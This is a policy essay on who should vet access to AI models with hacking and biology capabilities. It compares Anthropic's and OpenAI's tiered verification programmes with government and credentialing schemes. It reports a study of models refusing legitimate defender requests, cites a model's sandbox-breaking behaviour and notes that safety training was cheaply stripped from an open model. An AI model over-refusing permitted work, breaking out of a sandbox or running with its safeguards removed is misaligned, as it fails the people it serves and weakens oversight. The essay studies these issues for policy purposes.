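# Who should decide who may use dangerous AI capabilities: developers, governments or independent credentialing bodies

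## What has to be decided before anyone gets access

Some AI models can now find flaws in software and write working code to exploit them, and some can do parts of a biologist's job. The companies that build these models have started to keep the full versions for users who pass vetting, and to sell everyone else a version that declines certain work. Vetting means finding out who an applicant is, what they want the capability for, and whether they are trustworthy. The developer could do this itself, or it could accept the verdict of a government or of a professional body like those that already certify accountants and security testers.

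### One model sold two ways

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, launched two products. It put Claude Fable 5 on sale to everyone and, in collaboration with the US government, released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through a programme called Project Glasswing. Both share one underlying model, as Anthropic said at the launch and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported.

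Fable and Mythos differ in their safeguards. Fable runs behind classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and stop the main model from answering them. When a classifier flags a question about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Mythos runs with the cyber safeguards lifted. By Anthropic's early count, more than 95% of Fable sessions never set off a classifier, and in those sessions the two products perform about equally. They also cost the same, so a Mythos customer has approval to use the model without the cyber safeguards rather than a better model.

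That approval makes a large difference. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave another of its models, Claude Opus 5.5, five attempts at each of ten multistage hacking challenges under three safeguard settings. For a user without approval, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the lowest grade of approval, meant for defensive work, 4 attempts succeeded and the safeguards intervened in the other 46. With the next grade, for authorised attack testing, the safeguards never intervened and the model completed 34 of the 50. The test was small and Anthropic ran it itself, but it used the same model under all three settings.

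The boundary between the two products also moves, which changes what users need vetting for. At launch most biology and chemistry questions went to the weaker model, and NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected the complaints that followed. In August Anthropic rewrote its classifiers' rules, which cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 brought another reduction in November, but it still blocks exploit writing, most biology research and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

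### Why refusing everyone does harm too

Dangerous AI capabilities are dual-use. They serve defenders and researchers as well as attackers, often through the same request. A security engineer writes an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. In two examples from Constantin, the developer of a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. Giving nobody full access would be the simplest policy, but it would also block this kind of work.

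Anthropic asked its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, using a family of viruses that gene therapies use as delivery vehicles. Someone designing a dangerous virus would want the same skill. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at the task, though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for it.

A filter that reads only the text of a request will therefore make mistakes. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it conceded that making safeguards both strong enough and precise enough was a major challenge. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate requests from defenders. It used 2,390 exchanges between students and three language models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional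 attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague non-answers as refusals. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for hardening a system against attack, which is an essential part of a defender's work. The models date from 2024 and a pattern-matching script counted the refusals, so these percentages are not a reliable description of current products.

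Another of their results is less dated. Students who stated that they had permission, for instance by writing that they were on the defending team, were refused more often (21.8% against 11.6%). When the researchers removed the statement from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues treat this as a failure of the models, and for the students it certainly was one, but it's hard to see how a model could do much better from the text alone. Anyone can type that they are a defender, and attackers routinely do. The basic argument for vetting people as well as filtering prompts is that a claim of authority becomes useful when somebody has checked it beforehand, outside the conversation.

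Giving defenders access has had visible results. Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations and added about 150 in June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That figure counts flaws found, whether or not they have been patched, and comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners. The company thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

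Even so, refusing everyone access would have left many of those flaws for someone else to find. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in that forecast because it makes early access for defenders look urgent. But if the forecast is even roughly right, withholding the capability from defenders gains little time.

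Whoever decides on an application can mistakenly refuse someone who would have used the capability legitimately (a wrongful refusal) or approve someone who goes on to misuse it (a wrongful admission).

A policy framework from 2025, known as differential access, tries to manage both by shaping who gets a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. It offers three approaches:

- Promote access: spread lower-risk capabilities as widely as possible, including by actively helping defenders to adopt them.
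- Manage access: give riskier capabilities out in tiers, with more for users who pass stricter checks.
- Deny by default: keep the most dangerous capabilities from everyone except a few selected defenders.

Access to Mythos was close to deny by default in April. By October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger programme with three tiers, access looked much more like managed access. The framework mainly advises developers on how to choose among these approaches, which is a separate question from whether developers should be the ones choosing.

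### The six tasks

Determining who gets access involves at least six decisions. The rules Anthropic publishes for security professionals, in its *Cyber Verification Program*, already give several parties a role.

1. Deciding that a capability needs restricting. Somebody tests the model and concludes that the public should not have all of it. Anthropic did this for Mythos. The US government intervened as well, with an export control order of 12 June 2026 after which Anthropic switched off both Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
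2. Writing the eligibility criteria. These settle what kind of applicant qualifies for what. Anthropic writes them. An individual researcher can apply for defensive work, for example, but only organisations can apply to do attack testing.
3. Checking identity and purpose. Somebody establishes that applicants are who they claim to be and do the work they describe. Anthropic asks for photo identification or business registration details. From testing firms it also accepts outside evidence, such as accreditation by CREST, an industry body for security testing.
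4. Deciding the single case. This hospital, that consultancy, yes or no. Anthropic decides, but for the top tier, which covers attack testing of power grids and flight systems, it reviews every application together with the US government. Its rules leave open whose view prevails if the two disagree.
5. Monitoring and revoking. Somebody watches what admitted users do and shuts out the ones who abuse their access. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data for this purpose, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation. It has stepped in over biology too, in the episode behind Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.
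6. Hearing appeals. Somebody reconsiders a refusal or a withdrawal. Under Anthropic's rules a refused applicant can apply again after seven days, to Anthropic.

Access decisions can broadly be made in two ways. In private gatekeeping, the developer writes the eligibility criteria and decides each application itself. In delegated vetting, a government, a professional body or an outside service decides who is eligible, and the developer acts on that decision. Anthropic's two lower tiers are private gatekeeping by this definition, even though the paperwork mentions CREST. CREST accreditation is a credential, a checkable statement by a recognised body that a firm meets set criteria. Anthropic treats it as evidence and warns applicants that meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

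Both terms describe who sets the criteria and who rules on applicants, but leave open who declares a capability dangerous, who reads the logs and who hears complaints. Car hire has divided similar tasks among several bodies for decades. The state tests drivers and can revoke their licences, the hire firm sets its own minimum age and checks licences, and a court may settle disputes over damage. Someone likewise has to choose between "private" and "delegated" for each of the six tasks in AI access. With three candidate bodies, there are 3⁶ = 729 ways to assign those tasks, not counting arrangements in which two bodies share one.

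Proposals for controlling access can look more complete than they are. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, compare three ways of sorting AI systems into access tiers. Developers can do it themselves, which is fast but lacks independent verification. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carries authority but is slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluation body that publishes the tiers, the evidence each one requires and the conditions of access. This would settle which capabilities to restrict and most of the criteria for access, but someone would still have to review each application, such as one from a hospital.

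The table sets out the three idealised arrangements. In each, one body does everything it can. They are useful mainly for seeing which arrangements a real programme combines.

| Task | Developer | Government | Credentialing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding that a capability needs restricting | Tests the model against its own thresholds | Sets a threshold in law or issues an order | Publishes a technical standard |
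| Writing eligibility criteria | Programme terms | Licensing rules | Certification or membership rules |
| Checking identity and purpose | Own staff or a hired service | Official records and background checks | Examiners and professional references |
| Deciding the single case | Approves the account | Grants a licence | Grants a credential that the developer honours |
| Monitoring and revoking | Reads usage data and closes accounts | Inspects records and withdraws the licence | Investigates complaints and withdraws the credential |
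| Hearing appeals | Second review inside the company | Administrative appeal, then the courts | Independent panel |

Some of these cells are much harder to fill than others. The developer or the cloud company hosting the model holds the usage data, so a government or credentialing body can monitor users only with that company's help. Developers and credentialing bodies, in turn, mostly depend on governments to check identity, because states issue passports and keep criminal records.

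Developers can also reduce the need to vet users by changing the product. Customers on Anthropic's business plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities, without joining the verification programme, according to Help Net Security. With this kind of mediated access, the product limits what a user can ask of the model, which partly substitutes for a background check.

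All of this assumes that the developer keeps the model on machines it controls. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer can't cut off a user by closing an account. Users can often remove the safeguards too. Toh and Jain cite work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Somebody can still decide whether to publish such a model, but once it is published, nobody can vet its users.

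### From GPT-2 to Mythos 5.2

The earliest well-known attempt to hold back a language model ran into this limit. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version because it worried about misuse such as automated disinformation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Selected research partners got the larger versions early, which was vetting on a very small scale. For everyone else, the staged release only delayed access. Under the 2026 programmes, the developer decides who gets access and can reverse that decision later.

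The main dates, including the Glasswing launch as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic touts AI cybersecurity project with Big Tech partners* (2026), are these:

- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and publishes only a small version.
- November 2019: OpenAI publishes the full GPT-2 model.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic opens Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing.
- 9 June 2026: Anthropic launches Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for approved users.
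- 12 June 2026: The US government issues its export control order, and Anthropic suspends both models.
- 1 July 2026: Users report that Fable 5 is back.
- 6 August 2026: Anthropic announces looser biology safeguards on Fable 5.
- 6 October 2026: Anthropic merges Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, with three tiers of access.
- November 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, still one model with two sets of safeguards.

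## The case for letting developers decide

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a programme that gives approved users a less restricted model. In both, the company writes the criteria and decides nearly every application itself. The argument for private gatekeeping rests mostly on what a developer can see and do that an outside body can't.

### How Anthropic admits users

Anthropic began by choosing who could use Mythos Preview. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Anthropic and eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, bringing the total to about 50. About 150 more joined on 2 June, from more than 15 countries, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200. Anthropic declined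 to name the new organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

Anthropic chose partners based on how much damage an attack on their code could do. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. But Anthropic had no formal programme yet for deciding on requests for access, and organisations spent two months lobbying it, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

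The Cyber Verification Program replaced the lobbying with an application form. Before October it offered one level of access, which covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Applicants prove who they are in an online portal, describe their security work and attest that they have certain protections in place. Even the lowest tier, Defense Access, requires a second proof of identity at sign-in, and at least every seven days organisations must replace the keys that connect their software to the model.

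Red Team Access covers authorised attack testing, and Anthropic asks applicants for outside evidence. A testing firm needs one piece of evidence in its own name, such as an accreditation, full membership of an international association of incident-response teams, or a recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. A small firm with none of these can instead provide a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted sample of recent client work. For the top tier, Specialized Access, applicants must show they have authority to test systems such as power grids and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though it says high demand is slowing its Red Team responses.

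Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs a separate approval for each service, and it can be removed for serving them without one. Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse across many requests and keeps most customers' data for 30 days to do so, Help Net Security reports. It can restrict a member's access or end it. Some rules are enforced automatically. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until the number of users comes down.

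Biology has a separate programme, because approval for cyber work leaves the biology safeguards in place. In September Anthropic announced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it had developed with the US government. Participants use Mythos with safeguards meant for professional research and development. Anthropic had already enrolled its first participants, but its announcement gave no entry criteria, and IntuitionLabs (2026) described the programme that month as invite-only, so it began much as Glasswing had. By November organisations could apply, according to Help Net Security.

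### How OpenAI admits users

OpenAI relied on identity checks from the start. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot that opened on 5 February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Individuals who verified their identity through an automated process met fewer refusals on security work. A smaller, invite-only programme offered more permissive models. For everyone else, automated monitors sent high-risk traffic to a weaker model, much as Anthropic's classifiers do.

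The programme grew quickly. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published on 14 April, announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer requests and to analyse compiled software without the source code. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reported that on 30 April the company promised to extend the programme to federal, state and local government, and to smaller operators such as hospitals, school districts and water utilities.

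The programme is now called Daybreak, and since 10 August it has had two tiers: Daybreak Blue for defensive work, and Daybreak Red for attack testing and exploit development. An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and register two secure ways of signing in, one of which must be a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy off it. OpenAI lets the applicant start identity verification only after meeting these requirements. This order makes sense because an account approved to use a less restricted model is well worth stealing. A user who later turns off the account protection, or no longer has a qualifying key, can lose approval and must verify again.

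Organisations follow a different route, in which they describe their security work, say whether they are a government body or work for one, and agree to answer further questions before and after admission. Red requires a separate approval and stronger verification. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires yet another approval, and organisations using it through the API must send their requests from network addresses registered in advance. Members may use Daybreak only internally, and OpenAI directs firms that want to serve customers to a partner programme.

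The table sets out the five cyber tiers as they stood around the start of December.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Photo identification or business verification | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Accreditation, certified testers or published work | Penetration testing, exploit development |
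| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems; joint review with the US government | Attack testing of critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Identity check and, for individuals, a hardware key | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval with stronger verification | Penetration testing, exploit development |

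OpenAI also vets biologists, asking for a verifiable affiliation and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Someone at a software company would therefore have trouble justifying research on pathogens. Google, a Glasswing partner, tried something similar on a smaller scale in April 2025, when it offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, to selected organisations and professionals who applied to use it for research.

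### Limiting the product instead of vetting the person

A developer that controls the product can also make the user's trustworthiness matter less by offering the model's skill for only one defensive job. On 21 August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Mythos had been added to Claude Security and that partners' defence tools would follow. Claude Security scans for flaws, reports them and suggests patches for a person to review. Its users don't need a place in the verification programme, and Anthropic has far less need to know what else they might have asked the model to do.

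Anthropic applies the same reasoning to security firms that build on Mythos. In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and the customer receives only finished results, such as a report or patched code. In a constrained product, customers use a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for both, but not yet for products in which customers write their own prompts. With the first two, Anthropic vets one firm and one design, and the firm can then serve many customers whom Anthropic has never examined.

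Product limits replace only part of the vetting. They are good at blocking requests for an exploit but less good at establishing whose code is being scanned. If a scanner works on any code it receives, a customer can use it on their own code or on the code of someone they plan to attack, and a list of unpatched flaws is valuable in either case. Anthropic still has to know something about its customers, though less than it would need to know before giving them an open prompt.

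Mediated access strengthens the case for developers in one respect, because they can redesign what a person receives, whereas a licensing office or professional body can only approve or reject the person. For example, a hospital that would never get through a Red Team application can still have its code checked.

### Why the developer is well placed

OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The request could come from an engineer about to fix them or from an intruder who has stolen the code. To tell the two apart, somebody needs to know what the model can do with the request, who sent it and what the account did before and afterwards. The developer already has most of this information.

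The first argument for developers is that they know their models, which helps them see where vetting matters. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often its models respond to advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only with Red access, completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and a completed request is not necessarily a working attack. But if the figures are roughly right, wrongly admitting someone to Blue adds very little risk of this kind compared with the large risk of wrongly admitting someone to Red, so a sensible gatekeeper would put most of its effort into vetting for Red. An outside body could reach the same conclusion only if OpenAI shared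 the results, and it would need new results for every model.

New models arrive often, and developers can change their access rules quickly. OpenAI's November rules reduce refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic opened its programme to constrained products within two months of saying it wasn't ready to. A law that made such distinctions would cover superseded models by the time it took effect, and a certification exam that changes every few years would also be out of date.

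A developer can also keep monitoring users after granting them access. A credential reflects only what the examiner knew when it was issued, whereas usage data can show that a penetration tester has started probing a bank that never hired them. The developer can then close the account immediately. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected, apologised and invited the users to apply again. This at least inconvenienced any defender in the middle of an investigation, but it also removed anyone the fault had wrongly let in.

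Monitoring and admission also work together, and I would make this the central point if I were arguing for developers.

A gatekeeper that can monitor users closely can admit people it is unsure about, perhaps at a lower tier of access, and see what they do. One that issues a credential and then can't monitor the holder has to screen applicants more strictly, so it will turn away more legitimate ones.

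Developers also risk being blamed for misuse. If an approved user uses Mythos to attack a hospital, the press will name Anthropic, no matter whose background check failed. That gives the company a reason to be careful even where no law requires it. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios in June that the company was being deliberately conservative at launch, even though this meant diverting some legitimate security work away from Fable.

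### Kraakman's conditions

Lawyers were arguing about private gatekeepers long before AI. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the American legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should make private parties, such as accountants and lawyers, liable for failing to stop other people's misconduct. These parties can often prevent a wrong simply by withholding their cooperation: a fraudulent share offering can't go ahead if no accountant will sign the accounts. Kraakman set four conditions:

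- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties don't deter the wrongdoers.
- Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or inadequate.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

AI access easily meets the first condition, because criminal penalties do little to deter a hacking group that works for a foreign state or lives beyond the reach of extradition. The second condition is that private incentives are inadequate, since Kraakman saw no need to impose a legal duty where they were already sufficient. The case for purely voluntary gatekeeping therefore depends on this condition not being met, because it assumes that developers' own incentives are good enough.

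Most of the difficulty lies in the third condition, that gatekeepers be able and willing to stop misconduct. Developers can clearly cut off an account, but they see less of what it is doing than the argument from monitoring implies. Anthropic's new system for large customers, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, runs automated checks on records stored in the customer's own cloud, and by default the customer carries out any human review. This helps a bank with strict privacy duties, but works poorly if the person misusing the model is on the bank's security team.

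A developer may also lose sight of who uses its models, and how, when another company runs the servers. Anthropic excludes most customers of Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from many developers, from its verification programme because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of flagged activity. OpenAI warned in April that it might have less visibility into users who reach its models through other companies' platforms. In August it nevertheless offered both Daybreak tiers through Bedrock (*Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026), though the arrangements behind the two companies' offers may differ.

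The phrase about market alternatives is even harder to satisfy. An applicant whom Anthropic refuses can try OpenAI, and an attacker whom both refuse can wait for open-weight models to catch up. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, note that these models have tended to trail the best ones by about eight months. They call this time an adaptation buffer, because defenders can use it to fix things before attackers have the same tools. On that estimate, a developer's restrictions can work for months but probably not for years. This limit applies whoever the gatekeeper is. But applicants moving from one company to the next is a problem specific to private gatekeeping, and a government could in principle solve it by binding every developer.

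Kraakman's fourth condition concerns cost, and banking offers an encouraging precedent. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, an essay by Helton, a security practitioner, compares the Cyber Verification Program to the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out. Banks identify each customer, learn what that customer's normal activity looks like and give extra scrutiny to risky ones. They do this for millions of accounts, so the cost is evidently bearable. However, the law also requires these checks, and regulators fine banks that don't carry them out. Legislators decided that fear of embarrassment wasn't enough to make banks act, even though banks have plenty to lose from a money-laundering scandal.

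### Revenue and threat intelligence

Developers' willingness to refuse people depends partly on money, because refusing someone often means giving up a paying customer. Both companies also sell to the same security teams, so the stricter one risks losing business to the other.

The developers have a partial reply. OpenAI states that no contract or purchase guarantees access to Daybreak, and *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure operators, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to seek subsidised use. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing and charges no more for Mythos than for Fable. It would also be irrational for any developer to risk a catastrophe for one consultancy's subscription.

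The reply is weaker for large customers, whose contracts are worth far more. Companies also often use free credits to win business, and Anthropic's launch terms already stated the price that participants would pay once the free usage ran out. A commercial relationship is sometimes a condition of entry. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, that scheme is for selected institutions with service agreements. None of this shows that either company has admitted someone it should have refused. But the fear of blame has to outweigh a steady commercial incentive to admit customers, and a developer can be blamed only if the misuse comes to light. If an attacker uses Mythos to find a flaw and quietly exploits it six months later, the victim may never learn which model was involved.

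The commercial motive also gives developers a reason to avoid wrongful refusals, however, because each one loses them a sale. Most licensing offices have no such incentive. The objection therefore seems to me a better argument for outside checks on developers' decisions than for taking those decisions away from them.

Developers' lack of secret intelligence is the more serious weakness. A developer can check a passport and a company registration, but it generally can't know that a respectable-looking consultancy is a front for a foreign intelligence service, or that someone is blackmailing one of its testers. Governments sometimes do know these things and have good reasons not to publish them.

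Developers have some threat intelligence of their own. OpenAI said in a launch post quoted by Fortune (2026) that its enforcement included threat intelligence, and Anthropic has threat intelligence specialists on its safeguards team. Such teams are best at seeing misuse on their own platforms, which they can observe across many countries and in detail that few agencies could match. This helps with users who start behaving badly, but much less with a patient applicant who behaves perfectly until approved.

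Anthropic's criteria require judgements of the second kind. It may refuse an organisation because of the risk that someone might divert the capability or compel access to it, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It presumably shares its top-tier reviews with the US government partly because it can't assess such risks alone. OpenAI's April plan also included closer intelligence sharing with governments. A developer can reasonably keep the final decision while taking advice from people with secret information, but the need for that advice shows that the developer's knowledge is not enough at the most dangerous level.

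### A small cohort or a wide pool

Developers that control access themselves can differ widely on how many people to let in. In the spring, Anthropic had given access to about 50 organisations, while OpenAI was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

The small cohort makes sense because a handful of companies maintain the operating systems, browsers and cloud services that everyone else depends on. One patch from Microsoft protects millions of people who never applied for access. A developer can also get to know fifty partners much better than five thousand. The drawback is that everyone else has to wait, and Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if that number were only 200,000, Anthropic's 200 partners would be one in a thousand of them.

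OpenAI argued for replacing case-by-case selection with clear, objective criteria and automated checks. This approach is fairer to independent researchers with no contacts at Anthropic, and it can be extended to more users. But automated checks can verify identity more easily than trustworthiness. A criminal with a genuine passport and a hardware key can pass the checks for both, and OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect its measures to prevent all misuse.

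Comparing headcounts somewhat overstates the contrast, because most people in OpenAI's larger pool got the more restricted product. In OpenAI's own test, Blue access barely changed how its general model handled advanced attack requests. By November the positions had partly reversed. An individual researcher could apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2 with reduced cyber safeguards, whereas OpenAI kept its standard safeguards on the Astra models, its flagship line, for anyone without Red access, which individuals can't apply for. Both companies had much the same structure by then, with broad access to defensive help and tight limits on who could use attack tools.

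Ee and Kraprayoon wrote in June that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete strategy for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. A water utility or a small hospital may have nobody who can run a model, judge its findings and install a patch without interrupting the service. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to identify these defenders, pay for tools that suit them and send engineers to help. Approval from either company would be only one step in that process, and for many hospitals it would not be the hardest.

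## The case for letting governments decide

The first argument for government vetting is that governments can get information about users that developers lack. A government can find out that an applicant has a fraud conviction in another state, or that an intelligence agency suspects the firm she works for.

### What a government can find out

Anthropic cannot tell a real passport from a decent forgery by looking at a photo that an applicant sends. The state that issued the passport can check it against its own register, then look up the holder in criminal records, court files, immigration records and terrorism watchlists. Intelligence agencies can add secret information, which helps most with patient applicants, whom developers are worst at catching.

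People also have more reason to tell the truth to a government than to a company. In the United States, lying to a federal agency about something that matters to its decision is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Someone who lies on a company's form mostly risks losing the account. The harsher penalty won't deter a foreign spy, but it will probably deter a consultant who is tempted to invent a few clients.

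A government can also make one refusal binding on every developer in its jurisdiction, so that a rejected applicant can't go to another company there. It has no such power over developers abroad.

Courts and voters can also check a government's decisions about access. When a US agency refuses someone under a statute, it generally has to give reasons, and a court can overturn the refusal. Voters can eventually replace the people in charge. A company's customers can take their business elsewhere, but that does little for people whose water supply fails after an attack, most of whom were never customers.

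### Deciding who needs help first

Anthropic chooses Glasswing partners by how much damage an attack on their code could do, which puts Microsoft near the top and leaves out the county hospital. A government might rank defenders differently, because it knows which small utility supplies a naval base and which obscure supplier's products are used in every power grid. It can also spend public money on defenders who would bring a developer little revenue.

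Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt make this case in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. They argue that developers design their access programmes without a full view of the threats, whereas the government has classified intelligence and knows which systems its own missions depend on. They also write that federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators appear less involved in these programmes than big technology firms are.

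One example is software that the government owns and maintains itself. Glasswing partners look for flaws in commercial and open-source code, which leaves this software out. No vendor will patch it either, so if federal agencies don't get a capable model and use it on their own code, nobody else will do the work.

Cost is another obstacle. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. A hospital could get approval and still be unable to afford much scanning. The two authors want federal officials to negotiate access agreements with developers that cover cheaper models as well as the best ones, and to help operators who can't switch a system off to patch it.

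The claim about threats is hard to dispute, since companies mostly don't have classified intelligence. The claim about neglected defenders is weaker, because the memo gives no count of who had access and describes the programmes as they were soon after launch. OpenAI's late-April expansion plans and the June release of Mythos 5 both included infrastructure operators.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also propose government programmes that would run alongside those of the developers, but they don't ask officials to take over the decision on each applicant. Their argument is good support for letting a government decide whom to help first. Deciding whom to keep out is a different job, because an official who knows which dams matter doesn't necessarily know which penetration testers are dishonest.

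### How the United States vets people who handle pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory worker in Ohio with ties to white supremacist groups, bought three vials of plague bacteria by mail order. The seller, the American Type Culture Collection, was a private supplier that sold microbes only to laboratories, so Harris used the letterhead of a laboratory that didn't exist. The supplier grew suspicious when he phoned to complain about slow delivery. Owning plague bacteria was legal at the time, so prosecutors charged him with fraud.

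Congress ordered controls on the transfer of such microbes the following year. After somebody posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, it added controls on the people who handle them. The result is the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together. "Select agents" are the pathogens and toxins on a published list, such as Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. Someone who wants to work with one goes through these steps:

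1. The laboratory registers with the programme. It names the agents it will hold, everyone who will have access to them, and a responsible official who answers for compliance.
2. Each person on the list sends the FBI an application form and fingerprints.
3. The FBI carries out a security risk assessment, searching its databases for disqualifying conditions that Congress has set in law.
4. The FBI reports what it found to the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, which approves or refuses the person.
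5. Approval lasts for up to three years, after which the person needs a new assessment. The agencies can withdraw it sooner.
6. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also judge whether the person is suitable before granting access, and keep watching afterwards.

Most of the disqualifying conditions appear in official records. The law bars anyone facing charges for, or convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. It also bars fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country illegally, people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, and people who have been committed to a mental institution. Nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism are barred unless they are permanent residents. In 2004 Congress added people who act for terrorist organisations.

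In all these cases the agencies must refuse. They may choose whether to refuse one other group, people whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects, sometimes on the basis of secret intelligence, of terrorism, involvement with a violent organisation or working for a foreign power.

A person the agencies refuse has 180 days to appeal in writing, with supporting facts, and can go to federal court if the refusal stands. Congress also allowed the government to ask the judge to read evidence privately when disclosure would harm national security or an investigation. The judge can order the government to hand over a redacted copy. A person who can't read the full file is at a disadvantage in arguing against it, but an independent judge has at least read it.

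The programme addresses one of the better objections to government vetting, that AI changes too fast for legislation. Its disqualifying conditions concern people, so they don't go out of date as the science advances. The list of pathogens can, so the agencies must review it at least every two years. An AI statute could likewise fix the conditions for users and let a technical agency decide which models those conditions apply to.

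It also divides the work, so no single institution has to be good at everything. Congress sets the conditions, the FBI checks people against them, a health or agriculture agency makes the decision, the laboratory monitors its own staff, and a court can review the decision.

The comparison with AI is weakest on scale, because the programme covers between 200 and 300 institutions, while Anthropic foresees hundreds of thousands of potential users for advanced cyber tools. The FBI also has few records on people who have spent their lives abroad. And the assessment looks for a bad history, which some dangerous people don't have. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who had worked with anthrax for years with full authorisation. Ivins died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone wasn't conclusive. The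 case is part of the reason laboratories must keep monitoring their staff.

### The order of 2 June

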